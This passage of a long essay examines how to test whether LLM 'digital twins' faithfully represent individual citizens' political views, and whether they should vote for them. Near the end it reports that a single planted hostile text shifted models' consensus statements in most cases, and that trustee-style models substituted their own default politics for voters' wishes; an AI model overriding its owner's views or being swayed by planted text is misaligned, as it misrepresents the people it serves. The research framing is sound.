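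*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also warns that a person's experiences reach a model as cues in a text, which can bring in whatever tends to accompany them. To a woman who grew up in public housing, that fact means particular neighbours and a particular landlord. In a prompt, it may also suggest an income, a party and a view of the police. Because of that one line, her digital twin could match her support for public housing but get her view of the police wrong.

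### The dispositional reply

Someone might answer that a position is just a set of dispositions. On this view, a person's digital twin represents her position if, across enough varied cases, it would answer, make trade-offs, argue and change its mind as she would, whatever process produces that behavior. This extends the dispositional account of a position from survey answers to everything the person would do with her views.

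The reply has support in the philosophy of mind, although it is probably a minority view. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes several theories of belief. According to narrow dispositionalism, believing something means being disposed to act and reason in certain ways, so some AI systems could have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel's wider version adds dispositions to have certain conscious experiences. Representationalism, which most philosophers of mind probably accept in some form, requires an internal state that represents what the system believes.

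A twin doesn't need to believe anything to represent someone who does, just as a good biography can represent its subject's politics without having any. A representationalist could therefore deny that a twin has beliefs and still accept that it represents its owner's. Whether any twin has the right dispositions is a harder question. Schröder and colleagues' results are evidence that the models they tested do not, because a model with the right dispositions would not ignore the word "rightfully".

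Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give some reason to expect better from newer models. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which players look for a hidden enemy, and social science experiments with unknown results. They asked a model 16 differently framed questions about each case. In some they asked for a probability, in some they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and in some they offered a bet. They used the answers to some questions to infer a single number for how strongly the model believed, say, that the patient was ill, and then used that number to predict the other answers.

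The predictions ordered cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This is hard to explain if capable models respond only to wording. But the study concerned models' own beliefs about facts, and a twin could be just as coherent while consistently expressing someone else's position. A twin can also be too coherent. In Peng and colleagues' study of hidden fees, conservatism correlated more strongly with opposition to regulation among the twins than among the people.

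### Which observations would separate the two views

Sceptics and defenders of the dispositional reply should expect different results when questions are reworded or concern new issues. If twins respond to wording rather than meaning, they will miss small changes that matter to the people they represent and react to rephrasings that don't. They will also do much worse on issues too new for the training data to contain many similar texts. If they have the right dispositions, their errors should depend little on how familiar the wording is.

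The changes would have to matter to the particular person being modelled. Almost everyone distinguishes rightful from wrongful convictions, so a model can get that right by knowing about people in general. Suppose instead that two neighbours of the same party, age and education both vote against a power station, the man because of its cost and the woman because she fears an accident. It would be more telling if halving the price changed the man's vote and his model's, while the woman and her model still voted no.

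A twin with the right dispositions should also behave consistently across tasks. If a woman would never trade away her vote on abortion, her twin should rank that issue first, refuse offers for the vote and use her reasons to defend her position in a debate. A twin that ranked the issue first and then sold the vote would reproduce what she says about her priorities but not her disposition to act on them. The Stanford class saw hints of this, but nobody has compared how a large group of people and their twins rank, trade and argue over the same political issues.

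## How to test fidelity separately from vote accuracy

An agent that copies a voter's party and an agent that represents her own views can predict her votes equally well. To tell them apart, a tester has to choose the questions more carefully or ask for more than votes. Researchers already use some such tests and have proposed others.

Suppose Anna is a 58-year-old pharmacist who usually votes for a centre-right party. She has answered 200 yes-or-no policy questions that her digital twin has not seen, and the twin predicts 140 of her answers correctly (70%). A demographic baseline, which always gives the most common answer among people of her age, sex, education and party, predicts 130 correctly (65%). The twin's five-point lead is a poor measure of how much of her position it has captured.

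### Questions on which she departs from her group

The baseline is wrong on exactly the 70 questions where Anna disagrees with most of her group. A twin needs more information about her than her group membership to get these right.

| | Questions | Twin right | Twin wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna agrees with her group | 130 | 112 | 18 |
| Anna disagrees with her group | 70 | 28 | 42 |

The twin departs from the group on 46 questions, rightly on 28 and wrongly on 18. A simple score compares how often it departs when Anna does with how often it departs when she doesn't:

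28/70 − 18/130 = 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26

A perfect twin would score 1. An agent that always copies or always contradicts the group scores 0, and one that departs from the group at random will average 0.

With a similar purpose, Peng and colleagues checked their twins for stereotyping, and the twins failed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* looked separately at people with unusually high or low personality scores.

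Some of Anna's 70 departures will be slips, since a misread question is more likely to put her in the minority than in the majority. The tester can reduce this problem by asking her the same questions again a few weeks later. If she repeats 52 of the 70 answers and the twin is right on 26 of those, it has found half of her stable departures, compared with 40% of the original 70.

The result also depends on how the tester defines Anna's group. If she is a devout Catholic and the baseline ignores religion, a twin could predict many of her departures from the baseline by treating her as a typical Catholic. A good score shows that the twin uses information that the baseline lacks, but that information may be about another group she belongs to.

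### Picking her out of a crowd

A tester can also rank many real people, including Anna, by how closely their answers match the twin's. Anna might rank third among 100 randomly chosen people, but even a twin given only her age and party could be closer to her than to most of the other 99. The comparison group should therefore consist of people who resemble her. If she ranks sixth among 20 people from her own demographic group, the twin is closer to her than to 14 of the other 19, or 74%, where guessing would average 50%.

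One such result means little, because a twin that answered at random would rank her sixth or better 30% of the time. With 100 twins, each tested against its own crowd of similar people, the average would be accurate to within about three points. This test measures individuation, as the correlation across people does, so a twin can get many answers wrong and still pass if it is less wrong about Anna than about the people similar to her.

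Human judges can do the picking instead. *Who are you?* describes a game in which a judge exchanges messages for up to ten minutes with someone they know and with an impersonator, then guesses which is which. When the impersonators were friends of the target, judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, a score that guessing would often produce. A machine that fools such judges has therefore done what people's friends can already do.

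The machine in the study imitated the paper's lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old, and drew on his autobiography, a personality test and about ten years of his messages. Judges chose it over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds and chose the real author over it in 13 of 20, but either result could easily be due to chance.

Even a clear win would not have shown that the machine could reproduce the author's political views, because the players discussed how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb. In the rounds between friends, judges relied mostly on vocabulary, typing habits and traits such as sociability, and rarely on values. Style and opinions may also require different methods. *Who are you?* cites a similar test in which further training was better at capturing a person's everyday chat style, but looking up their relevant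 messages worked better for their opinions and preferences.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, offers a framework for such tests, though no results yet. He separates three questions: whether a clone behaves like a particular person, whether it passes for a human being, and whether it behaves like an individual with something to lose. A fictional character can pass the second test without resembling anyone. For the first, he measures how well judges can tell the clone from the original:

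advantage = |2 × share of correct guesses − 1|

The advantage ranges from 0 for judges who are right half the time to 1 for judges who are always right. The 13 correct guesses out of 20 give an advantage of 0.30. But luck in either direction counts as skill, so judges who merely guessed would average about 0.18 over 20 rounds.

Brunet would vary the judges, from strangers to spouses, and run the tests for ten minutes to six months. As of July 2026 he knew of no study in which judges had interacted with a clone for weeks or months. He also cites experiments in which people considered moral traits more essential to someone's identity than memories. Judges who know the person well may therefore notice wrong values if they have enough time and a suitable topic. For Anna's twin, a good judge would be a friend who has argued about politics with her for years.

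### Changing one fact

Anna opposes a bill to merge two hospitals because it would lengthen ambulance journeys. Her AI twin opposes it too. The tester asks both to rate the bill from 1 to 10, then changes one fact at a time.

| Version of the bill | Anna | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 |
| With extra ambulances | 7 | 4 |
| At half the cost | 4 | 7 |

For each change, the twin's error is its own shift minus Anna's:

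(t₁ − t₀) − (a₁ − a₀)

Here t is the twin's rating and a is Anna's, with 0 marking ratings before the change and 1 marking ratings after it. The error is 1 − 4 = −3 for the ambulances and 4 − 1 = +3 for the cost. These errors would cancel out in a plain average, so the tester should average their absolute values, which gives 3 points. The twin matched Anna perfectly on the original bill, but it reacts to cost as she reacts to ambulances.

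Changing facts about a bill is the most direct way to check whether a twin's answers depend on the considerations that matter to the person. The test works best when the changes distinguish between likely reasons for an answer. For example, naming a different party as the bill's sponsor would show whether the twin was following a party cue. A twin that passes has been tested only on the facts that the tester thought to change.

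Anna is harder to test than her twin because she remembers the first version and can see what has changed. The tester can start a new session for the twin but may have to wait weeks before asking Anna again, by which time she may have changed her mind for other reasons.

A subtler problem is that changing one detail in a prompt can change other details that the model fills in. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this with 40 grocery products. They varied each product's price from zero to twice its normal level and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details that the prompt had left out. At higher prices, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase of the product, higher prices for competing products and a longer shelf life.

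They then asked the model and 991 people whether they would buy each product. People bought less as the price rose. The model's simulated customers bought more as the price first rose, then less as it rose further. This makes sense if a higher price also suggested a better product or more expensive rivals, but the test was supposed to change the price alone.

The same thing could happen with Anna's bill. If the cost is halved, the model might infer that a different party wrote the bill or that the merged hospital would be smaller. The twin's four-point shift would then not measure how much weight it gives to cost.

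Specifying more of the background, such as the customer's demographics, helped in Gui and Toubia's experiment but did not solve the problem. They also warn that including details in a prompt draws attention to things real shoppers might overlook. Mentioning a rival's price, for instance, makes the simulated customer compare prices. They prefer to tell the model how the experiment works, including that the price varies independently of everything else. This improved the results with every model they tested.

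That remedy has a drawback for a twin. Real bills don't state that only one fact has changed, and people also infer things they aren't told. If Anna suspects that a cheap merger means fewer nurses, her twin should suspect it too. A tester who wants to know how she weighs cost should give both of them the same explanation of the experiment. If the aim is to learn how she would respond to a real bill, the tester should leave the explanation out, then ask both what they had assumed about the staffing, the sponsor and the site. Their answers would show whether a difference in their ratings came from different values or different assumptions.

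Twins can also recognise a fact without using it well. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* used surveys from different stages of the Covid-19 pandemic and told models the date and what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely improved their predictions of people's answers.

### Confidence and knowing when to ask

If a twin gives a probability for each answer, the tester can check whether the answers it rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) obtained such probabilities from GPT-4o. Their 100 US participants had written about abortion and rated five statements on how well each captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The model predicted one of a participant's ratings from their writing and the other four ratings. Its average prediction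 was off by less than a point and rose roughly in line with the real ratings.

Probabilities also allow a twin to abstain. Suppose Anna's twin answers only when it assigns its best guess a probability of at least 80%, and refers all other questions to her. It answers 110 questions and gets 94 right (85%). On the 90 it refers to her, its best guesses would have been right only 46 times (51%). Its probabilities therefore give some indication of when it is likely to be wrong.

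The tester should also look at the 16 wrong answers the twin gave with high confidence. If 14 of them are on questions where Anna disagrees with her group, the twin is most overconfident about the views that set her apart. It would answer those 14 questions without showing them to her first.

A twin may give a probability of 50% because it has no evidence of Anna's view on fishing quotas, or because it has good evidence that she is torn over assisted dying. It should consult her in both cases before voting. But if it speaks for her in a debate, it should say that she is torn over assisted dying and that it has no evidence of her view on fishing quotas. One could test whether a twin can make this distinction by asking it how firmly she holds each view, then comparing its replies with her own rating and with how often she changes her answer.

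Brunet would judge a clone over long periods by what he calls its *climate*, meaning the probability of each response given the person's history and the situation. He considers it a category error to compare the clone with what the person did six months later, since she might easily have done something else. That seems too strong, because meteorologists test forecasts against the weather that occurred. One rainy day proves little, but a few hundred days can show whether it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Anna's later answers can test her twin in the same way, provided there are enough of them.

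### Asking again in other words

If a twin supports a bill in one wording and opposes it in another that means the same, at least one answer is not Anna's. A tester could check for this by asking both the twin and Anna about 20 issues, each in three equivalent wordings. Suppose the twin takes the same side all three times on 19 issues, and Anna does so on 15. The twin is more consistent than she is, which is a small failure of fidelity if her wavering reflects real doubt. An agent that only copied her party's positions could score 20 out of 20, so a high score doesn't show that a twin is faithful.

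The closest large test repeats questions without rewording them. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, borrowed their method from a declassified CIA report on how Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Their system asks ten background questions and then 40 follow-ups, each based on earlier replies. It looks up checkable claims on the web and finally repeats the background questions. They put 63 people and eight groups of AI personas through the procedure. These are the scores for the people and four of the groups, where 1 is best:

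| | Internal consistency | External consistency | Retest consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron (invented people modelled on national populations) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Character.ai (a commercial chat service, imitating public figures) | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Twin-2K-500 (twins of survey participants) | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| OpenCharacter (a model trained to play characters) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

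Internal consistency combines how often replies are substantive with how rarely they contradict earlier ones. External consistency combines how often replies contain checkable claims with how rarely web evidence refutes those claims. Both use the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either part is low. None of the eight groups matched people on all three measures, although some did better on one. Each group had only ten personas.

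Replies from the twins of survey participants were free of contradictions 98% of the time, compared with 94% for people. The twins' internal score was low because only 38% of their replies were substantive, compared with 86% for people. These twins lacked most of the information the interrogator asked for. When a political twin lacks the information to answer a question, "I don't know" may be the right reply, but this test would lower its score for giving it.

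A model can also easily repeat an answer that is still in the conversation. When Kim and colleagues started a new session, the survey twins gave the same answers to background questions about basic facts, such as age and work, only 79% of the time. The study excludes values and preferences, on the grounds that people often hold ones that seem to conflict. A high score is therefore evidence that a persona's life story is stable, but not that its political position is.

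### What she would put first

To test priorities, a tester can give Anna and her twin pairs of bills and ask which they would sacrifice to save the other. Six issues make 15 pairs. A standard measure of agreement between two rankings, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total. If the twin agrees with Anna on 11 pairs, then

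τ = (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random rankings average. The typical ranking among her party's voters might agree with hers on 10 pairs, giving 0.33. The twin is only one pair ahead. A random ranking would also get at least 11 pairs right about 14% of the time, so six issues are too few to establish much about one person.

The best available evidence concerns statements rather than issues. Fish and colleagues checked how often the model's predicted ratings put two actual ratings in the right order. They did so 87% of the time when both ratings came from the same participant, and 83% of the time when two people had rated the same statement. The second result means the model wasn't just learning which statements were popular. These are strong results, but the statements were about abortion, which divides people along a familiar line. A rule based only on whether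 each person wanted abortion to be legal might also have done well. Ranking abortion against hospitals and taxes would be a different task.

A twin that ranks issues correctly may still bargain badly, so the tester should also offer it trades and see whether it refuses the ones Anna would refuse.

### Her own verdict on the reasons

It seems natural to show Anna the twin's reasons and ask whether they are hers. The best-known result of this kind, 84% from Fish and colleagues, measures something slightly different.

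Researchers used GPT-4o to turn participants' views on abortion into five statements, each meant to express a whole viewpoint. A new sample of 100 people rated these statements and five others produced by a simpler method. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each of the GPT-4o statements, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 had said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

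The model had no information about the people who gave these ratings, so it did not predict anyone's view. The figure shows that five statements were enough to cover most people's opinions once each person was matched to a suitable one. The simpler method, a single prompt asking for five statements, reached 78%.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that such approval means much. The statements may be "simply vague enough to obscure disagreement", and people in a low-stakes experiment may be unusually open-minded. Lazar and Manuali expect people to be more discriminating when a real decision depends on the wording. They also point to the 16% who, they say, saw a significant divergence between the statements and the inputs behind them.

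That last point is weak. The raters had not supplied the inputs, yet all but one of the 16 said that their statement captured their view "well" or "very well". They also did not approve of everything, since the average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74 out of 6. Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life, so most of them were not vague. But the doubt about stakes remains, because the ratings had no consequences for the participants.

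Vagueness is a bigger problem when a person sees only her own twin's reasons. Anna would probably agree that she "wants good healthcare that the country can afford". She might also approve of an argument better than her own because it makes her sound thoughtful. In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended views they had never expressed.

Participants should write down their own reasons before they see those given by their twin, the model meant to represent them. The tester can then mix in reasons from the twin of a similar person. Suppose Anna approves of her own twin's reasons on 17 of 20 issues and the other twin's on 15. Her 85% approval is then much weaker evidence that her twin represents her in particular, because she also approves of 75% of the other twin's reasons. If she has to choose between the two without knowing which is hers, she might pick her own twin's reasons 13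 times out of 20. Someone choosing at random would do at least as well about one time in eight.

It also helps to measure how specific the reasons are. A follow-up study, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), used a language model to rate, from 1 to 6, how well a statement covered the specific details in a person's opinion. "Good healthcare" would get a 1, while a reason that mentioned ambulance journeys would score higher. A specific reason can still be wrong, so this rating is useful only alongside Anna's verdict.

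### What only a group of twins can reveal

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with questionnaires, because two tests can give similar scores without measuring the same thing. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* applies two of their standards to twins. *Construct representation* is whether twins and people produce their answers through similar processes. *Nomothetic span* is whether twins' scores relate to other measures as people's scores do. For example, if people who distrust companies also tend to want stricter rules on drug prices, their twins should show the same link to the same degree.

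In one part of the study, digital twins of about 2,000 people were 68% to 72% accurate on average across 17 tasks, depending on the model. But on individual questions, the correlations across people between the twins' answers and the people's own were mostly below 0.30. On about half the tasks, these correlations were no higher than random answers could produce.

Another part used personality questionnaires. Giving the models only the answers related to the trait being measured worked nearly as well as giving them everything, so the relevance of the information mattered more than the amount. The twins' scores were then related to other measures in much the same way as people's. But more than half of the individual questions on one of the two questionnaires, and fewer than half on the other, contributed differently to the twins' scores than to people's.

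A political example is a scale of economic conservatism based on questions about taxes and trade unions. If people's scores depend mostly on the tax questions and their twins' scores mostly on the union questions, Anna and her twin could have the same score for different reasons. These methods are established, but they compare patterns across many people, so they can't show whether Anna's own twin is faithful to her.

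### How many questions it takes

The standard error of a twin's accuracy, which is roughly how far the score tends to be off by chance, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 62% accuracy, the average for the Stanford class's agents, it is about 15 points for one agent tested on 10 questions and about 3 points on 200. Allowing two standard errors either way, the first agent's true accuracy could be anywhere from 31% to 93%, and the second's from 55% to 69%.

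Comparing a twin with a baseline takes even more data than this suggests. Anna's twin and her demographic baseline give different answers on only 46 of the 200 questions. The twin wins 28 of these and the baseline 18, a lead of 10 with a standard error of about 7, so the twin may not really be better. If the same pattern continued, the lead would reach two standard errors after about 370 questions in total.

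The same 200 questions give a clearer result when we look at where Anna departed from the group. The twin also departed from the group on 40% of those questions, compared with 14% of the questions where she didn't. This gap of 26 points is about four times its standard error, so the twin almost certainly captures something about Anna beyond her demographics, but we can't yet be sure that it predicts her answers better than her demographics do.

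These calculations treat the questions as independent, but ten questions about immigration may amount to little more than two or three independent tests of the twin. However many questions Anna answers, judging a method of building twins also requires testing it on many other people, including some with unusual views.

### Why the results should form a profile

A fair report on Anna's twin would list the results separately, with a comparison for each.

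| Test | Twin | Comparison | How established the test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out questions | 140 of 200 right | 130 for the demographic baseline | Standard |
| Departures from her group | 28 of 70 found | 16 if it departed at random | Related checks by Peng and colleagues; this count is a proposal |
| Crowd of 20 similar people | Anna ranks 6th | 10th or 11th by chance | Tried with human judges; a proposal for political answers |
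| Changing one fact | Average error of 3 points | 0 for a perfect match | Common for group averages; a proposal for individuals |
| Answers when at least 80% sure | 94 of 110 right | 77 if it chose them at random | Probabilities tested by Fish and colleagues; abstaining is a proposal |
| Three wordings | Same side on 19 of 20 issues | 15 for Anna | Repetition tested by Kim and colleagues; this version is a proposal |
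| Order of priorities | 11 of 15 pairs | 10 for her party's typical voter | Tested on statements; a proposal for issues |
| Choosing its reasons over a similar twin's | 13 of 20 | 10 by chance | Approval ratings are common; this comparison is a proposal |

Given these results, Anna might let the twin sort routine bills into ones to read and ones to skip. She would be unwise to let it vote on amendments, because it reacts to the wrong facts when a bill changes. She also has little reason to let it argue for her. Averaging the eight results would hide these differences, because a good score for consistent wording could offset a bad one on changed facts.

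There is no neutral way to weight such an average either. Someone who wants a twin to vote should care most about departures, changed facts and whether the twin asks when it should, while reasons matter more if the twin will speak in debates. A pollster may care about none of these if the errors cancel across thousands of twins.

Even a carefully designed combined score can obscure why a persona did poorly. The survey twins in Kim and colleagues' study scored 0.53 for internal consistency because they often failed to answer, though they rarely contradicted themselves. The score is a harmonic mean, which treats its two parts alike, so a persona that answered nearly everything but constantly contradicted itself could get the same score. Collecting more information about the person would fix the missing answers but might not reduce the contradictions.

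## Whether an accurate model may speak or vote for the person

Suppose Anna, the pharmacist, eventually has a digital twin that passes every test of fidelity and could read bills and vote on them while she is at work. Whether she should let it depends partly on whether she wants a delegate that votes as she wishes or a trustee that votes for what it judges best. An accurate model could serve as either. The answer also depends on whether people lose something by leaving politics to a model, even one that never gets their views wrong.

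### Burke's case against instructions

The classic defence of trustees is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave in November 1774 to the voters who had just elected him to Parliament. A colleague had told them that their instructions should bind their representatives. Burke agreed that voters' wishes should carry great weight and that a member should always put their interests before his own. But he thought a member also owes voters his judgment, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

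Edmund Burke argued that binding instructions from voters settle a question before anyone has discussed it, and that the people who issue them may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He also denied that Parliament was a meeting of ambassadors from rival interests. He believed that once elected, he owed his vote to the good of the whole nation, even when his constituents in Bristol wanted something else.

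The point about discussion counts against a twin that votes from a fixed record of its owner's opinions, but less against one that follows the debate and responds as its owner would. The point about ambassadors is harder to answer. If every citizen has an agent devoted to her alone, the agents form the kind of assembly Burke rejected, unless the citizens care about the common good and their agents reflect this.

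### Models as delegates and as trustees

*From Delegates to Trustees* compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. GPT-4o wrote a biography of each, including details of their work, family, health and politics. Four models voted on their behalf on ten contested subjects, including abortion, immigration and universal pensions, and on five subjects where experts largely agree: carbon emissions, vaccination, genetically modified food, free trade and fluoride in water. Each subject had two opposing proposals, such as raising tariffs and keeping them low.

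As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it never chose a vote directly. It scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare in the short and the long term, both if the proposal passed and if it failed. A formula then combined the scores for each outcome:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

Here α is the weight on the short term, and the trustee votes yes if U is higher when the proposal passes. (Another version used scores for six five-year periods and could give the later ones less weight.)

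One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Acting as her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. Acting as her trustee, it gave these scores:

| | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare passes | 55 | 70 |
| Universal healthcare fails | 75 | 50 |

If the short term has a weight of 0.8, failure scores 70 and passing scores 58, so the trustee votes no. At a weight of 0.2, passing wins by 67 to 55 and the trustee votes yes. The result flips at 0.5, so whoever sets the weight α decides how the trustee votes for Maria.

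The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every proposal, with no voter in the prompt. On the contested subjects these default views were mostly liberal. Trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted in line with them much more often than delegates did:

| Model | Delegate's agreement with the model's default | Long-term trustee's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
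| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On the other five subjects, most of the trustees moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% of votes to nearly 100%. But the models' default views on these subjects almost always matched the experts' views, so a trustee that only moved towards its model's default view would have produced both results. The experiment therefore can't show that trustees recognise when experts know better than the voter.

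GPT-4o mini was an exception. As a trustee, it voted on behalf of nearly every voter both to raise tariffs and to keep them low, and both to ban genetically modified food and to allow it. It seems to have scored passing almost any proposal as good for people. The four models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### Whose judgment the trustee uses

Most of the shift came from Republican and poorer voters. Delegates for Republicans agreed with the model's default on 19% of contested votes and long-term trustees agreed with it on 62%, so the two must have differed on at least 43% of those votes. For independents, agreement rose only from 78% to 81%, and for Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

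The models were probably partly substituting their own politics for the voters' and partly voting for what would benefit each person. The trustee prompts asked about benefits to the person, and poorer people often do stand to gain from public pensions and healthcare. The drop among Democrats also suggests that the models weren't only repeating their defaults. Personal benefit explains the votes on immigration less convincingly. The researchers chose that subject because experts disagree about it, yet support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%, and opposition to limiting it rose from 70% to 88%. It is hard to see how a model could have established that nearly everyone in such a varied group would gain.

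Even an accurate estimate of what benefits someone can be a poor guide to voting on her behalf. Margaret, another of the invented voters, is a staunch Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o scored a universal pension at 85 and 90 for her if it passed, and at 50 and 40 if it failed, so her trustee would vote yes whatever the value of α. Her delegate voted no because she believes in self-reliance. Margaret may understand that she would gain from the pension and still think it wrong. A trustee that counts only benefits treats her principle as a mistake about her interests. It also differs from Burke's idea of a trustee, because he wanted members of Parliament to consider the good of the whole country.

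The trustees' votes hardly differed on some proposals. On the universal pension, three of the four models voted yes for everyone, and the fourth did so 98% of the time. If a hundred people let such agents vote for them, one opinion would be counted a hundred times, which would in effect give the decision to the company that built the model. *From Delegates to Trustees* warns of this concentration of power.

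A better trustee might vote as Margaret would if she had more information and time to think. Her present answers can't show whether it has predicted that vote correctly. The natural check is to give her the information and time and then ask her, but by then she can vote for herself. Checking a sample of issues this way could still show whether the trustee can be trusted at all on the rest.

When someone has no settled view, even a delegate has to supply one. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the account of the Stanford class, quotes Burke on this problem and warns that an agent could quietly replace its owner's values with its own while interpreting them. A trustee has more room to do this, because it can attribute any disagreement with its owner to its better judgment. The 100 voters in the experiment were fictional, so researchers could not ask them whether they accepted that explanation,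 or check the delegates' predictions or the trustees' idea of a good life.

### Stand-ins in a group discussion

Jarrett and colleagues trained stand-ins for the participants in their consensus exercises. These stand-ins were delegates, and the only part of a participant's job they did was criticising the draft statement. Each stand-in's prompt contained the draft, the person's own opinion on the question under discussion, and what the person had written about other questions. Those other writings helped it predict the person's criticisms much more than demographic facts did.

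In one exchange about a wealth tax, a participant accepted the idea but warned that a severe tax would drive rich people away. The larger of the two trained models also agreed with the draft and gave the same warning. The smaller one wrote only that the draft captured the nuances well. The participant introduced the warning with "as I said earlier", which suggests that it was already in the opinion given to the models, so the larger model may have done little more than repeat it.

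Jarrett and colleagues judge representatives by outcomes, so they gave the mediating model either the real criticisms or the stand-ins' versions and compared the revised statements. One model estimated how much each participant would agree with each statement, and another judged which statement was better given the real criticisms. They tested this on groups containing 462 people whose writing they had not used in training. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when trained stand-ins replaced one member or the whole group, but it fell significantly with untrained stand-ins.

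The second measure revealed a weakness in judging representatives by outcomes. When a stand-in replaced only one member, even the worst model did nearly as well as the best. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard criticisms that differ from the others. A poor representative of someone with unusual views would therefore pass the test, because the mediator would have disregarded that person's own criticisms anyway.

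No participant saw the criticisms written in their name or said whether they accepted the resulting statements. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that people's own endorsement would be the strongest test. They built the stand-ins to simulate group decisions so that designers could improve a procedure before real people used it. They do not propose the stand-ins as substitutes for people who can be held accountable.

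### What people lose by staying away

Lazar and Manuali would object to such substitutes even if the participants endorsed them. They point out that builders extrapolate from what someone said at the start and so treat her preferences as fixed. They accept that a system that kept consulting her could solve this. Hidalgo would let owners correct their agents or withdraw their data at any time, and asks whether recorded preferences should expire. His answer is reasonable, although an owner who has stopped following politics may have no new views to report.

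Lazar and Manuali see a deeper problem in that agents keep opponents from meeting. If Anna argued about the hospital merger with a paramedic from the next town, she might come to see what his patients need and change her mind, or he might change his. They value such exchanges for the better opinions they produce, and also in their own right, because they can bring people closer to a common purpose. They also think that taking part in politics develops civic virtue, and that nobody can develop it through an agent.

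Hidalgo replies that he never meant to hand democracy over to "a senate of digital twins". A newspaper or university could, for example, publish how a congress of twins would vote on gun laws to start a debate among real people. He also notes that Chile, like Madrid, has struggled with low participation. Its Senador Virtual project has invited citizens to vote on Senate bills for more than a decade, but each bill attracts only a few thousand votes. So without an agent, people may often not participate at all.

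However, low turnout doesn't show that agents would draw people into debate. Gudiño-Rosero fears that people who are confident their twins vote correctly may stop trying to understand the issues, which he calls political deskilling. Neither he nor Hidalgo has evidence from people who have relied on such an agent for years.

The remaining objection is that the losing side may have less reason to accept the result. After an ordinary majority vote, losers can see that every vote counted equally and that theirs were fewer. Lazar and Manuali argue that this reason to accept defeat is missing when a language model turns people's opinions into a consensus statement, since nobody can inspect or reproduce how it did so. They extend the argument to personal agents because these also need a decision rule. The extension is weaker, because officials could count agents' votes by ordinary majority rule.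 But losers would still have to trust that thousands of strangers' agents had voted as their owners would have, and that nobody had tampered with them.

Gudiño-Rosero's experiments show why tampering is a serious concern. When he inserted one hostile text among the opinions a model used to draft a consensus statement, the statement's position (for, against or neutral) changed in 58% of cases. His best defence cut this to 20%. Without that defence, attacks arguing in favour turned 79% of neutral statements into supportive ones. Statements on divided questions were the easiest to manipulate, and it is on these questions that the losing side most needs to trust the result. The experiments tested mediating models, but a personal agent that reads bills and debates would also be exposed to text written to manipulate it.

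Supporters can answer that elected politicians often represent people badly too. Lazar and Manuali accept this, expect that agents could be made to follow a citizen's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and think the experiment is worth running. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, compares the agent to a lawyer hired for skills the client lacks. The owner decides how much freedom the agent has and steps in when she wants to. Agents can fairly be compared with politicians on how well they follow preferences, but politicians also have to defend their votes in public and can lose their seats. If Anna's agent votes badly, her neighbours have no way to dismiss it, because only she can.

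### If the twin were never wrong

A perfectly accurate twin could predict either how Anna would vote with the information she has now or how she would vote if she had followed the whole debate. Suppose a nurse tells Parliament that the merged hospital would have a stroke unit, and hearing this would have won Anna over. The first twin votes against the merger, which repeats the fault Burke found in instructions. The second votes for it, so Anna's agent has backed a bill she still opposes. It correctly predicted that the evidence would have changed her mind, but she hasn't heard it, so she can't defend her own vote to a neighbour.

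Either kind of perfection would remove one objection, that agents give people unequal influence. An agent that is right with probability *a* votes for its owner's side with probability *a* and for the other side with probability 1 − *a*. On average it is therefore worth

*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

votes to her. An agent that is 85% accurate is worth 0.7 votes, and one that is 70% accurate is worth 0.4. In the Brazilian experiment, models predicted left-wing and college-educated people better than others, so agents like these would give such people more influence. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that one has to ask for whom a twin is accurate. If every agent were perfect, every owner would have one full vote.

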